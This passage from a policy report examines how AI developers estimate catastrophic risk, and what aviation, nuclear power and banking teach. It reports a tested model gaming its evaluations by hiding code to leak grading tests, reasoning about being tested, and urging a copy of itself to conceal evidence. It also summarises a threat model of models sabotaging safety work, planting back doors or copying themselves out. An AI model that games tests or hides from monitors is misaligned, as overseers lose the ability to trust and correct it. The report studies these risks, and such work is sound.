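| OpenAI | Examples for each capability tier, none for manipulation | OpenAI says it models risks but shows no model | OpenAI says it estimates both for three of the four specified risks but shows only tiers | Overall judgement, guided by the tiers |
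| Google DeepMind | Threats that its tests should cover | "Main foreseeable paths" to harm, with no method | "Severe" and "significant" harm, with no figures | Capability levels, plus a safety case when a model reaches a critical one |
| Meta | Eight catastrophic outcomes in three areas | Each risk needs a causal path and a scenario that testers can simulate | Three risk levels in words | Depends on the risk level |
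| xAI | Five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | None for other risks | Harm above 100 deaths or $1 billion counts as catastrophic | Thresholds, but nobody with clear authority to apply them |

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two sets of rules. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which deals with its legal duties, covers all four of the Code's specified risks and includes harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is the company's own policy and concerns far more extreme events, such as threats to humanity's existence. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under this policy. A "low" rating in one of these reports therefore doesn't show that the risks covered by the Code are low, because the risk of an existential catastrophe could be low while the risk of a $1 billion cyber attack was high.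 The August report also has no threat model for manipulation or for cyber offence, the area with the best data for a quantitative estimate.

OpenAI's governance framework uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, whereas its older Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures set the minimum severity of harm but not its likelihood.

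OpenAI is still developing an approach to harmful manipulation. It argues that monitoring after launch is often a better remedy than testing before launch. This argument has some merit, since experiments can't measure a model's reach. But the Code requires every signatory to estimate this risk and define tiers for it, and OpenAI's public framework contains neither an estimate nor tiers.

Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, explains most clearly what a scenario needs. It holds workshops with experts to find new scenarios, but considers only outcomes that nobody could bring about today without general-purpose AI. This condition would exclude much of what the published cyber models measure, such as ransomware attacks, which already happen but become more frequent with AI.

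Mistral AI signed the whole Code but had published no framework of its own by June. That isn't necessarily a breach, because the Code doesn't always require a public summary.

### How a threshold takes the place of an estimate

Before a launch, OpenAI runs tests with thresholds set in advance. A score below the threshold can help rule out that the model has reached the next tier, but a score above it doesn't prove that the model has, so OpenAI also looks at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. It then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If it can't rule out that the model has reached a tier, it may act as though the model has. Finally, it considers whether the safeguards are strong enough for that tier.

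A risk estimate, such as Righetti's for bioterrorism, would come between the tier and the decision. OpenAI instead estimates risks "using risk tiers" where it considers this appropriate and practicable. The tier then serves as the estimate, although it describes only what the model can do, which is Level 0 on Paté-Cornell's scale of uncertainty.

A model reaches OpenAI's second biological and chemical tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because if every developer compared its model only with the best rival, each could add a little help and none would ever reach the tier. But a comparison with 2021 doesn't measure the uplift from launching a particular model.

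Developers probably do some risk modelling when they set their thresholds. Google DeepMind derives its critical capability levels from an analysis of paths to severe harm, and under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if there is a plausible causal path to such harm. Outsiders see the resulting thresholds but not the analysis, so they can't check whether the analysis still holds after, for example, the number of criminal groups doubles.

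A developer can also adopt another developer's threshold without a new analysis. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that draws mainly on the Code. Its biological tier refers to three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose developers had decided as a precaution that the models might have reached a similar threshold. Under the template, any model with similar benchmark results is presumed to belong in the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. Precaution is a good reason to add safeguards early, but a developer that copied this tier would be relying on three companies' uncertainty about what their models could do, and would still have no estimate of the harm.

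### How one risk became "low"

Anthropic's August report covers the period to 15 July 2026 and includes Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, "Model 2", which the company doesn't plan to release. One of its threat models concerns misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend. In this scenario, a misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. This would fall under loss of control in the Code.

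*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's account on LessWrong, follows Anthropic's argument step by step. Anthropic begins with eight pathways, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding back doors in code for later models to use, copying itself to outside computers or undermining decisions in a major government. Anthropic rates the risk from any other pathway as low, essentially because it tried hard to think of more and these were the best it could find. The weak point here, as with fault trees, is that the list may be incomplete. Anthropic also rates as low the risk that someone makes a model misaligned on purpose.

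Anthropic then divides the remaining risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely that harm is to get past the company's countermeasures.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Chance that countermeasures fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
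| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with likelihood | Low |

Several kinds of evidence support these ratings. Anthropic assesses each model's alignment, monitors how its staff use the models and has trained some models to be misaligned to see how visible the misalignment is. It has found misbehaviour, but no sign that a model secretly works against it. This is reassuring only if a model couldn't easily hide such behaviour, so the argument depends most on the claim that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities".

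An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this claim. Suppose that Anthropic is 90% sure of it. If the claim is true, the chance of severe misalignment in most situations is 0.1%, and the countermeasures fail 10% of the time. If it is false, the figures are 5% and 90%, because a model that can hide its behaviour from tests can probably hide it from monitoring too. The chance that such misalignment exists and gets past the countermeasures is

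90% × 0.1% × 10% + 10% × 5% × 90% = 0.459%.

About 98% of this comes from the case where the claim is false. An analyst using numbers would have to state how likely that case is. The words "very low" and "somewhat low" don't show how likely Anthropic thought it was.

Combining the separate ratings into an overall verdict takes judgement. Anthropic raised the overall rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that the company thought its arguments would still support "very low" but had become less certain of them. Allowing for uncertainty in this way makes sense and serves the same purpose as the Code's safety margin. But no published rule determines how the ratings in the table produce the verdict, so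 another team could accept every rating and still reach a different one. Anthropic also hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic (2026) describes its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", although the verdict is given in words. The misalignment analysis is still a risk model in the Code's sense, because it maps pathways. Critics can also see which claims to dispute. The LessWrong author, for instance, accepts the case that severe misalignment in most situations is unlikely but finds the arguments about other pathways unsatisfying.

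The report's chemical and biological section shows how a risk rating can depend on a mistaken assumption. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were off for 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months, until April 2026. The company hadn't noticed the gap when it published its first risk report in February. It has since raised its risk rating for weapons of a known type, though not above "low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If the February estimate had included the share of conversations that the filters covered, someone would have had to look up that figure and might have found the gap sooner.

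### What independent reviewers found

The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on nine developers across 37 indicators, and a panel of seven experts grades the developers, weighing the indicators within each area as they see fit. Risk modelling is one row in the evidence on how developers identify risks. That row compares each framework with Measure 3.3 of the Code, but the panel does not grade risk modelling separately.

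In its late 2025 assessment of risk modelling, the Future of Life Institute found no specific methods, lists of scenarios or complete risk models in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By June 2026, Anthropic had added threat modelling to its risk reports, but the other two still described no method. Anthropic's August report came out too late to affect the grades.

SaferAI rates frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a score of 0% means that a framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means that the developer carries it out in an exemplary way. The scores in the table date from July 2025, and most are for frameworks that the developers have since replaced.

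| Developer | Risk assessment (Future of Life Institute, 2026) | Safety framework (Future of Life Institute, 2026) | Overall score (SaferAI, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 22% |
| xAI | D- | D | 18% |
| Mistral AI | F | F | – |

SaferAI later extended its work to 12 developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each developer on 65 criteria and gives quotations and reasons for every score. Readers can therefore check individual scores, which is harder with a panel's average grade.

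In both sets of ratings, even the leading developers fall well short, but the two sets aren't independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its grades on safety frameworks, although its own panel does the scoring. Both sets also depend largely on what developers publish, so Mistral's F may reflect poor risk management or mainly a lack of published information.

An earlier comparison, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), looked more favourable to the industry. It searched the documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the safety measures in the Code's third draft, and for most measures it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This was evidence that the draft mostly asked for things that companies already claimed to do. The comparison didn't test compliance, and a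 sentence that merely mentioned threat modelling could count as a match. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* concluded that developers' practice was below the Code's standard, partly because they lacked transparent threat modelling and measurable thresholds.

### The case for thresholds and for secrecy

The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can measure them. METR's template, for instance, includes a cyber tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A company can test this before launch, when nobody can yet observe the damage the model will cause. A threshold also lets a company add safeguards without first settling a dispute about probabilities.

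In practice, many thresholds aren't this precise, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that they are rarely quantitative. Even a precise threshold becomes hard to apply when models are too capable for the tests to measure. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model hadn't reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By August, its best tests in this area no longer distinguished between stronger and weaker models. In this position, thresholds lose much of their advantage over risk estimates, because a developer has to rely on judgement with either.

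The companies do have evidence for better estimates. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic tries to measure how much its models helped real attackers by looking at the speed, scale and depth of their operations. With enough cases, such figures could replace some of the experts' guesses about how many more attacks criminals make with AI.

Developers also have reasons for keeping some of their analysis private. A detailed account of the steps to a biological weapon could help someone build one. OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Anthropic removed an entire appendix from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. But a company could publish its estimate of the expected harm, and how uncertain that estimate is, without revealing how an attacker would proceed.

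The AI Office may receive much more than the public does. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of a fuller document, and the Code requires modelling results and risk estimates in the Model Report. Low public ratings are therefore weak evidence that a signatory has broken its commitments.

However, unpublished material doesn't always make the case stronger. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report that rated the risk from automated research as very low, and Anthropic gave it additional non-public material. METR still concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report didn't adequately support that rating, and it criticised the rigour of the analysis. This was one section of one report, but it is a reason not to assume that unpublished material fills the gaps in a public risk assessment.

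Outsiders usually can't see which scenarios a developer rejected, how it chose its thresholds, whether it calculated any probabilities or how its experts reached a verdict. So they can't tell whether a company has no risk model or keeps a good one private. The documents may also change soon. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

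## How far can the estimates be trusted?

An estimate of AI risk can be wrong because the tests behind it are misleading, experts misjudge what the results mean, nobody has data on the last steps to harm, or a stronger model has since come out. Analysts have a partial remedy for each problem, but for the rarest and worst harms they can check only parts of the calculation, not the final figure.

### Three answers from one test

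In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret grading tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

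| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's skill if it could have solved the tasks honestly, and counting it as success overstates its skill if it couldn't. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

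This choice could determine whether a model is launched. If a developer's risk tier began at a time horizon of 24 hours, Sol would fall below it on METR's usual method and above it on the other two. An analyst with such a result should run the risk model under each treatment. If the low figure implied a success rate of 10% for the ten criminal groups in the earlier example, and the high figure implied 20%, the expected damage would be €60 million or €120 million a year. The AI Office should see both numbers. Closing the loopholes and repeating the test would be better still, if the launch date allows.

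METR concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable, although a trend can't reveal a sudden jump and the scores came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

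### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual or show less skill than it has.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR involved Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A falling rate of misbehaviour is therefore not enough to show that a model has become safer.

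One remedy is to avoid training models to produce more acceptable reasoning. OpenAI follows this practice, which makes its models less likely to disguise their intentions in their reasoning. A developer can also compare test results with what its staff see in everyday use. If staff catch a model breaking rules far more often than it does in tests, the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour. METR adds that a traditional evaluation before launch can't settle how far test results can be trusted, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

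### From the test to the real world

Even an honestly obtained score may not reflect how a model performs in real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how tests can both underestimate and overestimate a model. Testers may underestimate it because they give it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. For example, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on one attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10). Testers may overestimate a model because real tasks often have vague goals and results that are hard to measure, and a model that does well on well-defined exercises may do worse on them.

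Most tests also involve one model working alone, so they would have revealed little about the hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Choosing the wrong kind of test can also make an estimate wrong. Vanschoren notes that a model with mediocre general scores can still be dangerous if it readily helps with a cyber attack. Tests of harmful behaviour can catch this, but many cover only a narrow topic or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Fixed questions may also miss new kinds of harm, and skilled adversaries can get round them. Vanschoren recommends adding human testers who actively try to make the model misbehave, and monitoring the model after launch.

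Benchmarks with fixed questions also saturate once models can solve every question. New, harder tasks help for a while. Uplift trials do not saturate in this way, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat for every release, so it is probably best to run a few and check whether the cheaper benchmarks predict their results.

### Experts who differ by a factor of 100

Much of the reasoning from a test score to a harm depends on expert judgement. The hundredfold gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates that Jan and Charbel mention probably comes from an exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023.

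The institute asked 22 people for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks of reading and debate, the median answer fell from 25% to 20% in the "concerned" group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the "sceptical" group. The final medians differ by a factor of 167.

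The institute picked people because they disagreed, not because they were typical experts or superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at the charity that funded the exercise and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The exercise shows how far apart informed people can be, but not how common each view is.

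The sceptics and the concerned group started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct as a result. Lack of effort doesn't explain the gap, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well.

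Waiting for evidence may not help much either. One of the best questions the participants found, about tests of whether AI can act autonomously, would close only about 5% of the gap when it is answered in 2030. But when the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon a disaster would happen and how complete it would be. For the smaller, nearer-term harms that most published risk models cover, experts have often agreed at least on the order of magnitude.

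### What averaging does to a split

Suppose a panel of 11 includes people from both groups, and each person gives their group's final median. The table shows the panel's answer if someone from one group replaces someone from the other.

| Method | Six concerned, five sceptical | Five concerned, six sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 0.12% |
| Arithmetic mean | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| Geometric mean | 2.0% | 1.2% |

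One panellist's answer can change the median by a factor of 167. The arithmetic mean is more stable, but it barely reflects how low the sceptics' estimates are. If they had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the mean would still be about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the eleventh root of the product of the 11 answers, gives equal weight to equal ratios. None of the 11 panellists believes the risk is 10% or 2%, which are roughly the results that the arithmetic and geometric means give.

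An analyst who considers both groups equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean, about 10%, to calculate expected damage. But that equal weighting is a judgement, and readers can't see it in a single figure. It is better to report both groups' answers, 20% and 0.12%, and check whether the decision depends on which group is right. If a regulator would tolerate a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, both answers are far too high, and the regulator doesn't need to settle the dispute. Many of the sceptics found even their own figures worryingly high.

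Averaging forecasts works well when their errors are scattered around the truth. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. When forecasters fall into two camps, however, the average depends mostly on how many from each camp were invited. Disagreement between experts is also too large to leave out of the reported estimate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

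Estimates also depend on how organisers choose and question experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring as limitations of expert surveys. Organisers can test for framing effects by asking the same question in two formats, such as a percentage and "one in how many", and can send large differences back to the experts. To reduce selection bias, they can recruit from several communities and publish how they did so.

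### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Most experts whose forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament of 169 specialists and superforecasters, in which 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, the specialists had given the actual outcome an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

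Experts also underestimated AI progress in newer surveys. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, according to a commenter on the post, the set contained only 15 problems. Five correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%.

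Other reviews differ on how large the error is. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median forecasts for 2025 were fairly close. The one clear exception was Cybench, which SaferAI's cyber risk models use, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

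Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, included dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75%. Applying the same correction factor to every forecast would therefore be risky, because the right factor depends on the forecaster.

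A better remedy is to start from the current trend and ask experts to justify any departure from it. In the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation, and even the median forecast was not clearly better. This was partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events. Extrapolation won't predict a break in the trend, but it is a baseline that experts should have to beat.

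The record doesn't show whose views on catastrophe to believe. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as those who did badly. Most of these AI forecasts also concerned what models could do, and an expert who is wrong about when a model will solve a benchmark may still be right about how much it would then help a criminal.

### What a clean record can show

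Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe hasn't happened in 30 years. As with the ten contained incidents in the discussion of loss of control, the highest yearly probability *p* that is compatible with this record at 95% confidence is the one that makes such a record 5% likely. If the years are independent, this gives

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

A clean record of 30 years therefore can't rule out a risk of almost 10% a year. Confirming a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year from the record alone would take almost 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The record for general-purpose AI is far shorter. The four years since the launch of ChatGPT are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53%, and the models of 2022 are poor evidence about those of 2026 anyway. This calculation shows that the absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence of safety, not that the risk really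 is so high.

Bayesian statistics, which Touzet and colleagues recommend for combining expert judgement with sparse data, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an analyst considers a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000 equally likely. The analyst should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 51% after four years without a catastrophe, and to 57% after 30 years. Because these changes are so small, the result still depends almost entirely on what the analyst believed at the start.

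### Checking the steps instead

Most of the steps towards a catastrophe happen much more often than the catastrophe itself, or testers can make them happen. Suppose that one serious attack a year has to get past three independent barriers. If testers attack each barrier 64 times and never get through, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 4.6% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then below

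0.046 × 0.046 × 0.046 = 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000.

The 192 tests can support a claim that would otherwise need almost 30,000 years of observation, but only if its assumptions hold. The confidence that all three limits hold at once is about 86%, not 95%. If the same trick defeats all three barriers, the true risk could be as high as 4.6%, and it could be higher still if real attackers are better than the testers.

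Analysts can also check steps in a risk model against events after launch. In the first example, ten criminal groups made 20 attempts a year without the AI model, and the risk model predicted 30 with it. If investigators then counted 30 attempts in a year, that count would be almost nine times as likely at a rate of 30 as at a rate of 20. An analyst who had thought the two rates equally likely should then be 90% sure of the higher one. One year of counting ordinary attacks would provide much more evidence than 30 years without a catastrophe. The analyst would still have to rule out other reasons for the rise, for example by looking at crimes that AI doesn't help with.

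| Risk | Steps that analysts can check | What stays unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Attempts per group, success rates, losses per attack | Damage from a successful attack on a whole power grid |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory success with AI, share of dangerous requests that filters stop | How many people would try, how far a new pathogen would spread |
| Loss of control | Break-outs per thousand runs, time until staff notice | Whether people could stop a far more capable system |
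| Harmful manipulation | Number of people reached, opinions several weeks later | How much of an election result is due to AI |

These checks need data that developers and governments mostly don't collect in a usable form. Ziosi and colleagues note that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and are not interoperable. Developers also release little about how people use their models. A fall in reported incidents might therefore only mean that fewer people are reporting them.

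### Estimates that expire

On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking experts and superforecasters what 80% time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year had therefore appeared in less than three weeks.

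SaferAI's risk estimates take eight weeks to produce when human experts supply them, so an estimate could be out of date by the time it is finished. Analysts can make an estimate last longer by tying it to benchmark levels instead of a date or a named model, as SaferAI does, and by including levels well above those current models reach. Even then, it becomes outdated if attackers or defenders change their methods, and a capability test won't detect that change.

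Developers could also ask AI systems for fast new forecasts. On ForecastBench, a test that compares forecasts of real events, the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin so small that it could easily be chance. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse against the professionals than the best ten did.

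Risk models depend on answers to harder, conditional questions, such as how likely an attack would be to succeed if an AI model could solve a given task. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still rate these systems below the best superforecasters. This may be why the language model in SaferAI's cyber study sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help criminals less. For now, AI forecasts seem most useful for quickly checking whether people need to revisit an old estimate.

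### The dispute over numbers

With so many sources of error, some researchers doubt that developers should put numbers on these risks at all, while others think numbers are useful for debate. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argues that people in a policy debate find it much harder to see where they differ without a shared set of probabilities to start from.

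Touzet and colleagues add practical reasons for quantifying risk. With numbers, a developer can rank scenarios, find the step where AI adds most to the risk and put a safeguard there. The developer can also attach a confidence level to each estimate and see which uncertainty is most worth reducing.

Another advantage of numerical estimates is that they can be shown to be wrong. Superforecasters gave a figure of 2.3% in their forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad, so researchers know how badly they misjudged it. Had they written "unlikely", they could still claim to have been right, since unlikely things sometimes happen. This advantage applies much more to the estimates for individual steps than to the final figure, which nobody can check in the same way.

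Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and make estimates look more precise than they are, especially when people use the scores to compare very different risks or divide a budget. When a risk could unfold in many ways, a single score may also lead people to stop discussing it too early.

The other main objection is that relying on numbers favours risks that are easy to measure. Losses from ransomware can be measured in euros, but discrimination and damage to human rights have no obvious unit. If a developer ranks its risks by expected damage, a risk without a figure may in effect count as zero. The developer could prevent this by keeping such risks on the list and explaining why it ranked them where it did.

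Touzet and colleagues accept that quantitative methods aren't necessarily more accurate than others, that they always involve judgement and that people give numbers too much weight, particularly precise ones. Ziosi and colleagues accept that numbers are easier to compare and combine, and don't propose abandoning them. They want risk estimates to show uncertainty and the variety of paths to harm, but leave open how to do this. Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on both papers.

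The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far a decision can rely on a number. Verbal ratings also suffer from false precision, because an expert who chooses "moderate" over "high" is also guessing, and readers can't see how uncertain the guess is. A range such as "between €10 million and €300 million a year", given with the main reason for its width, shows this uncertainty better than either "€60 million" or "moderate". If the experts split into two groups, the developer should give a range for each.

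## How much risk is acceptable, and what do older industries teach?

A developer that expects its model to cause €60 million of damage a year needs a limit to compare that estimate with before it can decide whether to launch. Under the Code, each signatory chooses and justifies its own acceptance criteria, so one company could accept €100 million a year and another only €10 million, even if both used the same risk model.

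*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calls such a limit a "risk tolerance" and says it should combine a probability with a severity. The paper found that no AI developer had explicitly set one in this form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company 7% on setting a risk tolerance, because readers had to infer the limit from the company's capability thresholds. In older industries, regulators usually set the limit.

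### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance says that catastrophic failures, those that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

The figure comes from a simple budget. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident in ten million hours for all system faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults and gave each an equal share:

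1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion.

The number 100 was only a convenient assumption, but the calculation shows that a limit means little unless it specifies what it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives another example. US regulators set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged.

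A limit on AI risk would need the same care. If the limit were 3 in 10,000 for each scenario, a developer could split one scenario into five and accept five times as much total risk.

### Nuclear power

British regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule gives operators a reason to improve a plant that already meets the upper limit, though critics call it vague.

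One of the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. To estimate this, analysts have to model the weather, the evacuation and much else. The commission therefore also uses a goal for an earlier event, damage to the reactor core, which should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. An AI regulator could likewise limit how often agents escape from a test environment. This would be easier to check than a limit on deaths, but someone would still have to work out how often an escape leads to serious harm.

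Nuclear power also provides a case where modelling helped. Before 1975, reactor designers and regulators worried most about a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. That year the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used event trees and fault trees to compare many kinds of accident. It found that small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk than a break in the largest pipe did.

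Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew support for the study's summary. Two months later, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had the kind of accident that the study had warned about. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

The study didn't prevent the accident, but regulators took risk modelling more seriously afterwards. Risk studies had also shown that losing both mains and backup power could be a major danger, and in 1988 the commission required plants to be able to withstand such a loss for a set time. The modelling was valuable because it showed which accidents to work on, even though its figure for the total risk was unreliable.

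### Banks before and after 2008

Risk modelling misled banks. From the late 1990s, international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover trading losses. The models produced a figure called value at risk, the loss that a bank expected to exceed only 1% of the time. Many of the models used data from recent, mostly calm years.

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed the normal bell curve, nobody would expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe, so it is far more likely that the bank's models were wrong.

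Value at risk also leaves out the size of the losses beyond the cut-off. A bank with a 0.9% chance of losing €10 million and a bank with a 0.9% chance of losing €10 billion could report the same figure. Because a lower figure let a bank hold less capital, banks had little reason to look for flaws in a lenient risk model. An AI developer whose launch depends on a low risk estimate also has little reason to look for flaws in how it was made.

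After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, made three changes that bear on AI:

- Banks had to run their models on data from a period of severe stress.
- The committee decided to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.
- Banks also had to hold capital of at least 3% of their total exposure, whatever their models showed.

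Touzet and colleagues cite finance as a field where risk modelling has reduced risk. That may be true of ordinary losses, but the models failed on rare, extreme losses, which are the main concern with advanced AI.

### Fixed requirements

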